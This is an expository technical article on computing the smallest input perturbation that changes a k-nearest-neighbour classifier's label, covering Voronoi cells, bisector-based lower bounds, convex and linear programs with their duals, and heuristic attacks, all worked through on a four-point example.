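# Computing the smallest perturbation that changes a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer: exact and heuristic attacks

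## What is being computed: nearest neighbours, Voronoi cells and the minimum adversarial distance

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores a set of labelled training points. To label a new input, it finds the k stored points closest to that input and picks the most common label among them. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most widely used techniques in supervised learning, which is machine learning from labelled examples.

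Like other classifiers, k-NN has adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the output. Most research on them concerns neural networks, where attackers usually accept any small alteration that works. For k-NN, finding the smallest alteration is a reasonable goal, and in some cases it can be computed exactly.

Barceló and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. A 1-NN classifier trained on 4s and 9s labels a certain test image as a 4. Flipping 13 of its 784 black-or-white pixels changes the label to 9, and no smaller set of flips does. They call the altered image a "counterfactual explanation" because the 13 pixels show what kept the original from being classified as a 9. Security researchers call the same image a minimum-norm adversarial example, the term Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) use for what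 they search for in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*.

### The voting rule and its ties

The training points are x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers with a label. For an input z, the classifier finds the k training points with the smallest Euclidean distance ‖xᵢ − z‖ (the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates) and returns their most common label. An example with four training points in the plane, two classes, A and B, and the input z = (0, 0) is enough to show nearly all the important ideas.

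| Training point | Class | Coordinates | Distance from z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| a2 | A | (−1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| b1 | B | (2.2, 0) | 2.2 |
| b2 | B | (0, 2.4) | 2.4 |

With k = 1, only a1 votes, so the label is A. With k = 3, a1, a2 and b1 vote, and the label is still A, by two votes to one.

For two classes and odd k, Barceló and colleagues describe the rule in terms of a ball that grows around the input until it contains (k + 1)/2 points of one class, which becomes the label. With k = 3, the ball around z must contain two points of the same class. It reaches its second A point, a2, at radius 1.4, before touching any B point, so the label is A.

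*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of tie. In the first, two training points are exactly the same distance from the input, which makes the set of k nearest points ambiguous. In the second, the set is clear but no label has more votes than every other. An odd k prevents a tied vote between two classes but not among three, because three neighbours can have three different labels.

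When k is even, votes can tie almost everywhere in the space. Barceló and colleagues give an example on the real line with k = 2, where the odd integers belong to one class and the even integers to the other. The two integers nearest to almost any point then have opposite labels. With odd k and two classes, only ties in distance remain. Barceló and colleagues resolve these with an "optimistic" rule, which makes the label positive if any admissible choice of k nearest points has a positive majority. Ties can also be broken at random.

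### The minimum adversarial distance

Let f(z) be the label that the classifier gives to z, and let δ be a perturbation, a vector added to the input. The minimum adversarial distance is

$$\varepsilon^*(z) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z+\delta) \neq f(z).$$

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) calls this quantity the robustness radius, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu et al., 2019) the norm of the minimum adversarial perturbation.

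Any perturbation that changes the label has a norm of at least ε*, the minimum adversarial distance, so every successful attack gives an upper bound on ε*. Moving z to (0, 2) puts it 0.4 from b2 and about 2.24 from a1, so 1-NN returns B and ε* is at most 2 for k = 1. 3-NN still returns A there, because a1 and a2 are closer than b1. If z moves to (1, 1) instead, the nearest point is still a1 and 1-NN returns A. But b1 and b2 are now both closer than a2, so 3-NN returns B and ε* is at most √2, about 1.41, for k = 3. An attack on one classifier can therefore fail on the other, even though they share their training data and agree at the original z.

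Trying more attacks cannot prove that no smaller perturbation exists. That requires a lower bound, or certificate, which is a radius within which the label provably cannot change. The simplest certificate uses the triangle inequality. If the input moves by r, its distance to any training point changes by at most r. After such a move, a1 is at most 1 + r away and every B point is at least 2.2 − r away, so 1-NN still returns A if 1 + r < 2.2 − r, or r < 0.6. For k = 1, the minimum adversarial distance therefore lies between 0.6 and 2.

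*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves a general form of this argument, along with a version for larger k. For plain Euclidean distance, the set of k nearest neighbours cannot change while the perturbation is shorter than half the gap between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th distance. The theorem includes an extra factor for learned distances. In the example with k = 3, the gap is 2.4 − 2.2, so the certificate is only 0.1. This is very cautious, because it rules out b2 replacing b1 among the neighbours, which would only swap one B vote for another. Counting votes shows that the label is safe up to 0.4, since both A points stay closer than both B points while 1.4 + r < 2.2 − r. The neighbours can change without changing the label, and this matters more as k grows.

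An attack is tight if the distance it finds is close to ε* or, when ε* is unknown, to the best certificate. Wang and colleagues point out that a perfect attack and a perfect certificate would give the same distance.

Distance ties complicate the definition. If z moves right along the horizontal axis, it is equally far from a1 and b1 at (1.6, 0), and just beyond that point 1-NN returns B. If ties go to A, there is no smallest successful shift in this direction, because successful shifts can be arbitrarily close to 1.6 but not equal to it. Wang and colleagues write their constraints so that the tied point itself counts as a success. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, include a small gap, such as 10⁻⁵, in their objective so that the altered input lands clearly on the far side of the boundary. Either choice barely changes the distance,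 but code that ignores ties can report a point whose label has not changed.

### A changed label or a wrong label

The definition above compares the new label with the classifier's original label, but many papers compare it with the true label instead. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example against the true class. Sitawarin and Wagner's algorithm accepts a candidate when its k-NN label differs from the true one, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also uses the true label to define the minimal perturbation for another family of classifiers. Yang and colleagues describe the goal in prose as making the classifier output "the wrong label", but their formal definition only requires a different label.

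The true-label and predicted-label definitions give the same minimum distance when the classifier is right about z, but different ones when it is wrong. If the true class of z in the example were B, the minimum distance under the true-label definition would be zero, because z is already misclassified at δ = 0. Under the predicted-label definition it would still be at least 0.6 for k = 1, and the perturbation that attains this minimum might well correct the mistake.

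This affects published averages, because each misclassified test input adds a zero under one definition but not under the other. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the classifier labels z correctly, and report mean perturbations over correctly classified test images only. Yang and colleagues use a separate term, astuteness, for the probability that a classifier is correct on a fresh input and robust there up to a given radius.

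### What the attacker knows and may change

Sitawarin and Wagner state the usual threat model, in which the attacker has the training set, the value of k and the distance metric. This is the white-box setting; a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe labels. For k-NN, white-box access gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, since the training set is the model. The white-box assumption is natural for measuring robustness because ε* is a property of the classifier and does not depend on what an attacker knows.

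The attacker changes the input and leaves the training data alone. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* studies the reverse case, where the attacker inserts training points. The attack here is untargeted, meaning that any different label will do, whereas a targeted attack has to reach one chosen label. Applications may also restrict which inputs are valid. For example, Sitawarin and Wagner keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Such limits, which the four-point example doesn't have, can raise the minimum distance but never lower it, because they leave the attacker fewer options.

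### Bisectors and Voronoi cells

Which inputs are closer to a training point p than to another training point q? Square both distances and compare them. The term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains is linear in x:

$$(p-q)^{\top}x \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p-q)^{\top}(p+q).$$

The points equidistant from p and q form their bisector, the hyperplane through their midpoint perpendicular to the segment between them. In the plane, this hyperplane is a line. The bisector of a1 and b1 is the vertical line at 1.6, and the bisector of a1 and a2 is the vertical line at −0.2.

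The Voronoi cell of a training point is the set of inputs for which that point is the nearest. Under Euclidean distance, an input is at least as close to that point as to another training point when it satisfies a linear inequality. The cell contains the inputs that satisfy one such inequality for every other training point, so it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Together the cells tile the whole space.

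In the example, the cell of a1 is a vertical strip between −0.2 and 1.6. It has no lower limit, and its upper edge is part of the bisector of a1 and b2, which rises from a height of about 0.91 on the left to about 1.66 on the right. The input z is inside this cell. The cell of a2 is to the left, the cell of b1 is to the right, and the cell of b2 is above. Each flat piece of the boundary is a facet, which the cell shares with one adjoining cell. If z crosses the left facet, it enters the cell of a2 and its label is still A. The cells of b1 and b2 are the adversarial cells, where 1-NN returns a different label. So for k = 1, ε* is the distance from z to the nearest adversarial cell. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the boundary between the classes as a union of faces of Voronoi cells.

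The same construction works for larger k, with sets of training points in place of single points. An order-k Voronoi cell is the set of inputs whose k nearest training points are a given set of k. Each of these k points must be at least as close to the input as each of the other n − k training points, which gives k(n − k) linear inequalities, so the cell is convex. All inputs in a cell have the same k neighbours and therefore get the same label. The number of cells can grow very fast with k.

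With four training points and k = 3, each order-3 cell is defined by the one point left out, which is the farthest. At z that point is b2. There are only three cells, because a1 lies on the segment between a2 and b1 and so can never be the farthest. If b1 or b2 is left out, both A points vote and A wins. B wins only where a2 is the farthest, to the right of the vertical line x = 0.4 and above the bisector of a2 and b2. This region contains the point (1, 1) from the earlier attack.

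### Why the gradient is useless

If z shifts by 0.01 in any direction, all four distances change slightly, but their order and the vote stay the same. The label is constant within each cell and can change only at a boundary. The gradient, which measures how fast an output responds to a small change in each coordinate, is therefore zero inside every cell and undefined at a boundary where the label changes. Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient to choose which way to move the input, but the gradient of k-NN gives no direction. An attacker can either replace the vote with a smooth approximation and use its gradient, or work with the cells directly.

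### Two distances with different jobs

The classifier uses a metric to rank training points, and the attacker uses a norm to measure the perturbation. These are separate choices, though both are often Euclidean. Common norms are ℓ2 (Euclidean length), ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ∞ (the largest absolute change). For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has size 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.7 in ℓ1 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

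The classifier's metric determines the cells, while the attacker's norm determines only which point of a cell counts as closest to the input. Under an ℓ1 metric, as Barceló and colleagues illustrate, the points equally far from two training points no longer form a hyperplane, so the linear inequalities above no longer describe the cells. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* uses a learned metric for the classifier but measures perturbations in ℓ2, so its certificates need a constant that bounds how much the learned distance can change per unit of ℓ2 movement.

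Results also do not carry over from one attacker's norm to another, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm is stated. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes that lie on concentric spheres in d dimensions. The decision boundary that is as far as possible from both classes in ℓ∞ has an ℓ2 distance from the data that is smaller than the best achievable by a factor that grows like √d.

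### Convex programs and their duals

A convex program minimises a bowl-shaped function over a convex region, so a point that is lowest among nearby points in the region is lowest overall. Its dual is a maximisation problem whose value at any feasible point is at most the minimum of the original program.

Finding the point in an adversarial cell that is closest to z is a convex program when the classifier's metric is Euclidean. With an ℓ2 perturbation it is a quadratic program (QP), since the squared length of δ is quadratic and the cell's inequalities are linear. With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ it can be written as a linear program (LP). Wang and colleagues use the program and its dual to bound ε* from above and below. Any point in any adversarial cell gives an upper bound, even if the solver stops early. A lower bound requires a dual value for every adversarial cell, because an omitted cell might be the nearest.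 The certificate is the smallest distance that these values guarantee.

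## Quick upper and lower bounds before solving any program

For k = 1, convex programs give ε* exactly, but we can bound it closely using only distances between points and a few calls to the classifier. In the four-point example, these bounds put ε* for 1-NN between 0.915 and 0.992, compared with 0.6 and 2 from the rougher arithmetic in the previous section.

### Walking towards the other class

The easiest attack moves z in a straight line towards a training point from another class and stops where the label flips. With k = 1 this cannot fail, because the line ends at that training point, where 1-NN returns its label. Bisection finds a flip by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose two ends have different labels. The attack must report the end with the new label, since the other end is not adversarial.

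*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), which predates the paper discussed above, uses five bisection steps. The line from z to b2 is 2.4 long, and the label flips at 0.992. Five steps place the flip between 0.975 and 1.05, so the attack reports 1.05. A few more steps would remove nearly all of the excess over 0.992.

A more awkward problem is that bisection may not find the first flip on a line. The line can cross a thin adversarial cell, return to class A and only later enter class B for good. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may be much larger than the distance to the first flip.

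The choice of target matters more. In the example, b1 is the nearest class B point, but a1 lies on the way to it and remains the nearest neighbour until the perturbation reaches 1.600. Moving towards b2 changes the answer at only 0.992, although b2 is farther away. Wang and colleagues test one version that moves towards a single nearby point of another class and another that tries ten such points and keeps the best result. Sitawarin and Wagner's own version tries every point of another class.

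Their other baseline, the mean attack, picks the class whose mean is closest to z and searches along the single line from z towards that mean. This works with any classifier, but a class mean is not a training point, so 1-NN may not give it the label of its class. The mean of b1 and b2 is (1.1, 1.2), which is 1.20 from a1 and 1.63 from either B point, so 1-NN returns A there. The search has to continue past the mean, and the label changes only at a distance of 2.18. The attack also does badly on real images. For 1-NN on MNIST, Wang and colleagues report an average perturbation of 4.561, compared with an exact minimum of 1.491.

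For larger k, walking towards a single point may never change the answer. At b2, the three nearest training points are b2, a1 and a2, so 3-NN returns A along the whole line. The target has to be a group of points. Sitawarin and Wagner start with the nearest other-class point and repeatedly add the point of its class that is closest to the mean of those chosen so far, until they have k/2 points, rounded up. They then walk towards the group's mean. The "direct attack" that Yang and colleagues use as a baseline walks towards the centre of the k nearest other-class points.

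For 3-NN in the example, the group is b1 and b2, so the line is the same one that worked so badly against 1-NN. Against 3-NN, the label flips at 0.700. There, a1 is still the nearest neighbour, but b1 and b2 are both closer than a2 and outvote a1.

### The optimum need not lie on such a line

Sitawarin and Wagner write that trying every point from another class "finds the optimal adversarial example when k = 1", in time proportional to n. Wang and colleagues show that the result is not always optimal, and the four-point example is a counterexample. Moving along the lines to b1 and b2 changes the answer at distances of 1.600 and 0.992, while ε* is 0.930, as the exact attack in the next section confirms. The best altered input is about (−0.2, 0.908), slightly to the left of the line to b2.

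The attack only has to enter the cell of some training point from another class, and the closest place to enter need not be in the direction of that point.

Here the error is about 7 per cent, but it has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which the ratio grows with the angle between the line and the best perturbation. For example, suppose z is still at the origin and there are only two training points, a same-class point at (L, 0) and an other-class point at (L, 2). Their bisector is the horizontal line at height 1, so moving straight up by 1 is optimal for every L. The line from z to the other-class point crosses the bisector halfway along, at a distance of ½√(L² + 4) from z, which is 5.1 for L = 10 and 50 for L = 100.

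### Searching over directions with labels only

If the best direction does not point at a training point, an attacker can search over directions. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) do this in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, using only the labels that the classifier returns. Yang and colleagues use this attack as their black-box baseline for k-NN and say it was apparently the state of the art for non-parametric classifiers at the time.

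For a direction θ, the attack defines

$$g(\theta)=\min\{\lambda>0:\ f(z+\lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|)\neq f(z)\},$$

the distance to the first label change in that direction. The label jumps, but g usually varies continuously with θ, so an optimiser can work on g even though the classifier has no useful gradient. The minimum of g over all directions is ε*.

The search starts in the direction of some point from another class. It takes small equal steps along this line until the label changes, then bisects the last step, which makes it less likely to miss the first flip. To improve the direction, it adds a small random vector u, measures g again and estimates the slope as

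$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u .$$

Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.005, average 20 such estimates and move θ against the average. Later evaluations of g start from the previous distance and widen the interval by 1 per cent at a time until it contains the boundary. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which uses the same formulation, cautions that plain bisection works only in a small local region like this one.

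Their convergence theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the slope of g is close to zero, and this need not be the minimum. In the example, a search that starts towards b1 begins with g at 1.600. A small turn either way increases the distance, because the boundary there is a vertical line and the search already meets it at a right angle. Turning further towards b2 raises g to about 2.30 before it falls, so small steps leave the search at 1.600, no better than the straight-line attack. A search that starts towards b2 can turn left by about 12 degrees and reach 0.930. This optimum is a corner where two bisectors meet, so g has a kink there, and the main theorem, which assumes a smooth g, does not cover it.

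Yang and colleagues found that the simple direct attack gave smaller average perturbations than this search on eight of nine two-class datasets, for both 1-NN and 3-NN. They measured perturbations in ℓ∞, whereas Cheng and colleagues report ℓ2 distances, so the comparison may understate how well the search can perform. Still, the result is not surprising, because the direct attack can use the training set to choose one good line.

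The search also needs many queries. Cheng and colleagues used between about 23,000 and 126,000 against a neural network on MNIST, and the higher counts gave smaller perturbations. Later work mostly tries to reduce this number. *Sign-OPT* keeps only the signs of the changes in g. Finding a sign takes a single query, which checks whether the label has flipped at the old distance in the new direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a parallel line of methods, such as HSJA, which sample labels near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it.

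### A lower bound from half the gap

The triangle-inequality argument that gave 0.6 for the example works for any training set. Write Dᵢ for the distance from z to training point xᵢ, with i for same-class points and j for other-class points. For k = 1, the general bound is

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(\min_j D_j-\min_i D_i\right).$$

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove the bound for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as long as the same distance measures the perturbation. (A nearest prototype classifier is a 1-NN classifier whose stored points can be learned and are usually far fewer than the training examples.) The proof needs no coordinates or hyperplanes, so the bound is useful for learned measures of similarity between images.

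Its weakness is that it uses the worst case for each of two points separately. It allows z to move 0.6 straight towards b1 and, with the same movement, 0.6 straight away from a1. But a1 and b1 lie in the same direction from z, so moving towards one also means moving towards the other.

### A sharper bound from the bisectors

For Euclidean distance, the pair can be treated together. The altered input z + δ is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ when

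$$(x_j-x_i)^{\top}\delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(D_j^2-D_i^2).$$

The left side is at most ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ · ‖δ‖. Dividing gives the smallest movement that makes xⱼ as close as xᵢ:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\max(D_j^2-D_i^2,\,0)}{2\,\|x_j-x_i\|}.$$

This is the distance from z to the bisector of the two points, or zero if xⱼ is already at least as close. The example has four pairs.

| Distance from z to the bisector with | a1 | a2 |
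|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1.600 | 0.400 |
| b2 | 0.915 | 0.684 |

Before xⱼ can become the nearest neighbour, z must cross the bisectors between xⱼ and all same-class points. The movement is therefore at least the largest entry in the row of xⱼ. The attacker can choose the row, so

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \min_j\,\max_i\,C_{ij}.$$

The row maxima are 1.600 and 0.915, and the bound is 0.915. Wang and colleagues derive the same formula from the dual programs by allowing only one nonzero dual variable at a time. This gives a valid lower bound for each program without solving it.

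The bisector bound is never weaker than half the gap. When Dⱼ ≥ Dᵢ, factor the difference of squares:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{D_j-D_i}{2}\cdot\frac{D_j+D_i}{\|x_j-x_i\|}\ \ge\ \frac{D_j-D_i}{2}.$$

The second fraction is at least 1, because the direct distance between xᵢ and xⱼ cannot exceed the route through z. When Dⱼ < Dᵢ, the right side is negative and Cᵢⱼ is zero, so the inequality still holds. Now let i be the nearest same-class point. The largest entry in each row is at least the entry for this i, and so at least half of Dⱼ − min Dᵢ. Taking the smallest row gives the half-gap bound. ∎

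The two sides are equal for a pair when z lies on the segment between the two points, as it does for a2 and b1, where both sides are 0.400. Voráček and Hein prove the comparison more generally, when the classifier and attacker use the same ℓp distance. To show that the bisector bound can be strictly larger, they put z at 0, the same-class point at 1 and the other-class point at 2 on a line. The bisector bound is then 1.5. They print 1 for the half-gap bound, but their formula gives 0.5.

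Their proof also yields a faster version of the bisector bound that uses only the nearest same-class point. It needs one pass over the training points instead of a calculation for every pair, and it is still at least as large as half the gap. In the example, the column for a1 alone gives 0.915.

Sometimes the bisector bound equals ε*. The shortest path from z to the bisector that set the bound ends at a point on that bisector. If the other-class point is at least as close to this endpoint as every same-class point is, the endpoint is a successful attack (ties count as successes here) at exactly the certified distance. Voráček and Hein report that this happens frequently with their learned prototypes. It doesn't happen in the example, because the endpoint, about (−0.352, 0.845), is 1.59 from both a1 and b2 but only 1.35 from a2, so 1-NN still returns A. The attacker must move farther, a distance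 of 0.930, to get past both bisectors.

If the attacker uses another norm, only the denominator changes. The ℓ∞ length of xⱼ − xᵢ replaces its Euclidean length for an ℓ1 attacker, and the ℓ1 length replaces it for an ℓ∞ attacker. Under ℓ1, the example's lower bound becomes 4.76/4.8, or 0.992. The perturbation along the straight line to b2 changes only one coordinate and also has length 0.992, so it is optimal in that norm. The classifier's metric must remain Euclidean. If the classifier ranks points by ℓ1 distance, Voráček and Hein show that finding the ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance to the boundary between even two points is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected.

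### Lower bounds for odd k

Let m = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes that makes a majority. (Wang and colleagues write K for the number of neighbours and k for this index.) With two classes, the class whose m-th closest point is nearer to the input wins. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r changes the m-th smallest distance in each class by at most r, so half the gap between these two distances is a certificate. For 3-NN it is (2.4 − 1.4)/2 = 0.5, slightly better than the 0.4 obtained earlier by keeping both A points closer than both B points.

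We can learn more from the bisector distances. Suppose a perturbation changes the label from A to B. At least m of the k neighbours are now B points, and at most m − 1 are A points. Each of those B points must be at least as close to the altered input as every A point outside the neighbour set, so the input has reached or crossed the bisectors between that B point and all but at most m − 1 of the A points.

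Take one such B point. Even if the exempt A points are those with the most distant bisectors, the largest remaining distance is at least the m-th largest entry in its row. The perturbation must be at least this long for all m of the B points together. Among any m rows, the highest of these values is at least the m-th smallest over all rows. Hence

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \operatorname*{m\text{-}th\ min}_{j}\ \operatorname*{m\text{-}th\ max}_{i}\ C_{ij}.$$

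For 3-NN, m is 2. The second-largest entries in the rows for b1 and b2 are 0.400 and 0.684, and the second-smallest of these gives a lower bound of 0.684. The walk towards the mean of the B points gave an upper bound of 0.700, so the two bounds differ by less than 3 per cent. With k = 1 the rule reduces to the earlier one, and the same factoring argument shows that its bound is always at least half the gap between the m-th distances.

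The rule can be loose because it chooses the m − 1 exempt A points separately for each B point, whereas in a real attack the same A points are exempt for every B point. It also measures the distance to one bisector at a time, but the attacker has to be on the far side of many at once.

With several classes, the rule treats every label other than A as B. If A has m votes, it has a majority and wins however the other votes are divided, so changing the label still requires at least m neighbours from outside A. The proof uses only this fact, so the bound remains valid. It may be looser, however, because m neighbours from outside A are no longer always enough to change the label. For example, with k = 5, A still wins if it has two votes and three other classes have one each.

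Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, state the rule as a theorem for Mahalanobis distances, which are Euclidean distances after a linear change of coordinates. They contrast it with the exact calculation, which goes through possible sets of neighbours and takes time exponential in k. The bound needs only one table of bisector distances, which has at most n²/4 entries and is the same for every k. Only the rank of the entry to pick changes with k, and a standard selection algorithm finds the m-th largest entry in time proportional to the size of the table, for any m.

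One can leave out some same-class points to save time. This can only lower the m-th largest entry in a row, so the certificate stays valid, though possibly weaker. It can become invalid if other-class points are left out. In the example, the 1-NN bound without b2 would be 1.600, above the true minimum of 0.930.

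## The exact attack for one nearest neighbour: a convex program for each other-class point

The quick bounds place ε* for 1-NN in the four-point example between 0.915 and 0.992. To find the exact value, the attacker solves one convex program for each other-class point and keeps the shortest perturbation.

Wang and colleagues presented this method in 2019 as the first algorithm to compute the minimum perturbation for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Yang and colleagues derived it as a special case of their region-based attack, which also works on decision trees. They note that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell introduced the same 1-NN attack in concurrent work on training neural networks.

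### From distances to linear constraints

Fix an other-class point xⱼ. The altered input z + δ must be at least as close to xⱼ as to every same-class point xᵢ:

$$\|z+\delta-x_j\|^2\ \le\ \|z+\delta-x_i\|^2 .$$

With Dⱼ and Dᵢ again standing for the distances from z, the squared terms cancel and leave the same linear inequality that gave the bisector bound:

$$(x_j-x_i)^{\top}\delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(D_j^2-D_i^2).$$

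There is one such inequality for each same-class point. Stack the vectors xⱼ − xᵢ as the rows of a matrix A and the right-hand sides as a vector h. The shortest perturbation for this xⱼ solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\delta\ge h .$$

The square and the factor ½ make the algebra easier and do not change which δ is best. If rⱼ is the length of the solution, then ε* is the smallest rⱼ over all other-class points.

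### Which training points need a constraint

These constraints only make xⱼ closer than the same-class points, so another other-class point may be closer still. Yang and colleagues instead minimise over the full Voronoi cell of xⱼ, which takes a constraint for every other training point, whatever its label.

The two versions can give different answers for a single xⱼ. Suppose we add a fifth point to the example, b3, also of class B, at (0, 3). With same-class constraints only, the program for b3 gives a perturbation of length 1.282 that ends at (−0.2, 1.267), where b2 is closer than b3. The full cell of b3 begins at height 2.7, halfway between b2 and b3, so the full-cell program gives a perturbation of length 2.7.

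The two versions always agree on the minimum over all xⱼ. Every input in the full cell satisfies the same-class constraints, so removing the other constraints cannot increase the minimum. If an input satisfies the same-class constraints for xⱼ, and xₗ is the other-class point nearest to that input, then xₗ is at least as close as xⱼ, which is at least as close as every same-class point. The input is therefore in the full cell of xₗ, which the full-cell version also searches, so removing the constraints cannot decrease the minimum either.

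The shorter list saves a lot of computation when there are many classes. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images in ten classes of similar size, each program has about 6,000 constraints instead of 59,999.

For a targeted attack, Yang and colleagues search only the cells with the target label. If the constraints covered only training points of the input's own class, the solution could fall in the cell of a third class, so they must cover every training point that does not have the target label.

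### Polynomial time without a Voronoi diagram

The method depends on Voronoi cells, but it never builds the Voronoi diagram. A full diagram records the corners and edges of every cell. Wang and colleagues give the cost of computing it as on the order of

$$n\log n+n^{\lceil d/2\rceil},$$

which is exponential in the dimension d. For MNIST images, d is 784 and the exponent is 392.

Each program needs only the inequalities that define its region, of which there are fewer than n. Convex solvers can find the region's closest point to the input without listing its corners. This matters because a region can have far more corners than inequalities. For example, 2d inequalities define a cube in d dimensions, which has 2ᵈ corners. For d = 784, that is 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ corners.

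Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that convex quadratic programming takes polynomial time. Since there are fewer than n programs, each with d variables and fewer than n constraints, the whole attack takes time polynomial in n and d. Wang and colleagues contrast this with ensembles of decision trees and neural networks with ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), for which finding the minimum perturbation is NP-hard. The attack can still be slow, because a single MNIST test image produces about 54,000 programs.

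### The example solved

With δ = (x, y), the constraints for b1 from a1 and a2 are 1.2x ≥ 1.92 and 3.6x ≥ 1.44, which simplify to x ≥ 1.6 and x ≥ 0.4. The shortest perturbation that satisfies both is (1.6, 0), with length 1.6.

For b2, the constraints are

$$-x+2.4y\ \ge\ 2.38\quad(\text{from }a1),\qquad 1.4x+2.4y\ \ge\ 1.9\quad(\text{from }a2).$$

Considering one bisector at a time does not work. As we saw in the previous section, the closest point on the bisector of a1 and b2 still gets the label A. The closest point on the bisector of a2 and b2, (0.345, 0.591), also gets the label A, because its nearest training point is a1.

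Projecting onto the two bisectors in turn does change the label. The second projection is at about (−0.286, 0.958), which satisfies both constraints. But this point is 1.000 from z, and the straight-line attack changes the label at a smaller distance.

The best perturbation satisfies both constraints with equality. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2.4x = −0.48, so x = −0.2 and y = 0.908. The perturbation's length is 0.930, which is less than 1.6, so ε* = 0.930.

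In higher dimensions the solution can lie on many bisectors at once. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the programs for MNIST and found that an average of about 50 constraints determined the solution. Solving the quadratic program avoids trying every set of bisectors, which would take exponential time.

### The dual, and a proof that nothing shorter works

To show that 0.930 is optimal for b2, give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

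$$L(\delta,\lambda)=\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2-\lambda^{\top}(A\delta-h).$$

If δ satisfies the constraints, the subtracted term is at least zero, so L is at most ½‖δ‖². The minimum of L over all δ, allowed or not, is therefore a lower bound on the program. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Aᵀλ. Substituting this back gives the dual problem:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ D(\lambda)=h^{\top}\lambda-\tfrac12\|A^{\top}\lambda\|^2 .$$

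For any nonnegative λ with D(λ) > 0, every perturbation that satisfies the constraints for xⱼ has length at least √(2D(λ)). The bisector bound is the special case with one nonzero multiplier.

Strong duality means that the largest dual value equals the smallest primal value. Wang and colleagues derive it from Slater's condition, which requires some δ that satisfies every constraint strictly. The perturbation that moves z to xⱼ is such a δ, provided that no same-class point has the same coordinates as xⱼ.

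Geometrically, δ = Aᵀλ means that the best perturbation is a sum of vectors, each in the direction from a same-class point towards xⱼ. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, so a same-class point contributes to the sum only if the altered input lies on its bisector with xⱼ.

For b2, the multipliers are 0.304 for a1 and 0.074 for a2:

$$0.304\,(-1,\,2.4)+0.074\,(1.4,\,2.4)\approx(-0.2,\ 0.908).$$

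The dual value is about 0.4325, which is half of 0.930², so the primal and dual values agree. For b1, a multiplier of 1.333 on a1 certifies 1.6. The classifier's certificate is the smaller of the two values, 0.930, which equals the length of the attack.

Approximate multipliers still give a valid certificate. Rounding them down to 0.3 and 0.07 for b2 certifies 0.9298, slightly below the exact 0.9301. But the matching perturbation Aᵀλ is (−0.202, 0.888), which falls short of both bisectors, so 1-NN still returns class A at the perturbed point. An attack that solves the dual must therefore check the label of its final point and, if necessary, move it a little farther.

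### Linear programs for the other norms

A change in the attacker's norm leaves the constraints as they are. For an ℓ∞ attacker, add a variable t that bounds every coordinate of δ:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\delta\ge h,\qquad -t\le\delta_l\le t\ \ \text{for } l=1,\dots,d .$$

For an ℓ1 attacker, each coordinate gets its own bound tₗ, and the program minimises their sum:

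$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \sum_{l=1}^{d}t_l\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\delta\ge h,\qquad -t_l\le\delta_l\le t_l\ \ \text{for } l=1,\dots,d .$$

Both are linear programs. By Yang and colleagues' count, the first has d + 1 variables, the second has 2d, and each adds 2d constraints to those in A.

| Attacker's norm | Program | Best altered input | ε* in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | quadratic | (−0.2, 0.908) | 0.930 |
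| ℓ∞ | linear | (−0.2, 0.908) | 0.908 |
| ℓ1 | linear | (0, 0.992) | 0.992 |

In all three norms the smallest perturbation reaches the region of b2, since reaching the region of b1 takes a perturbation of size 1.6 in each. The ℓ1 attacker does not use the corner where the two bisectors meet, because the sideways step of 0.2 adds more to the norm than the smaller height removes.

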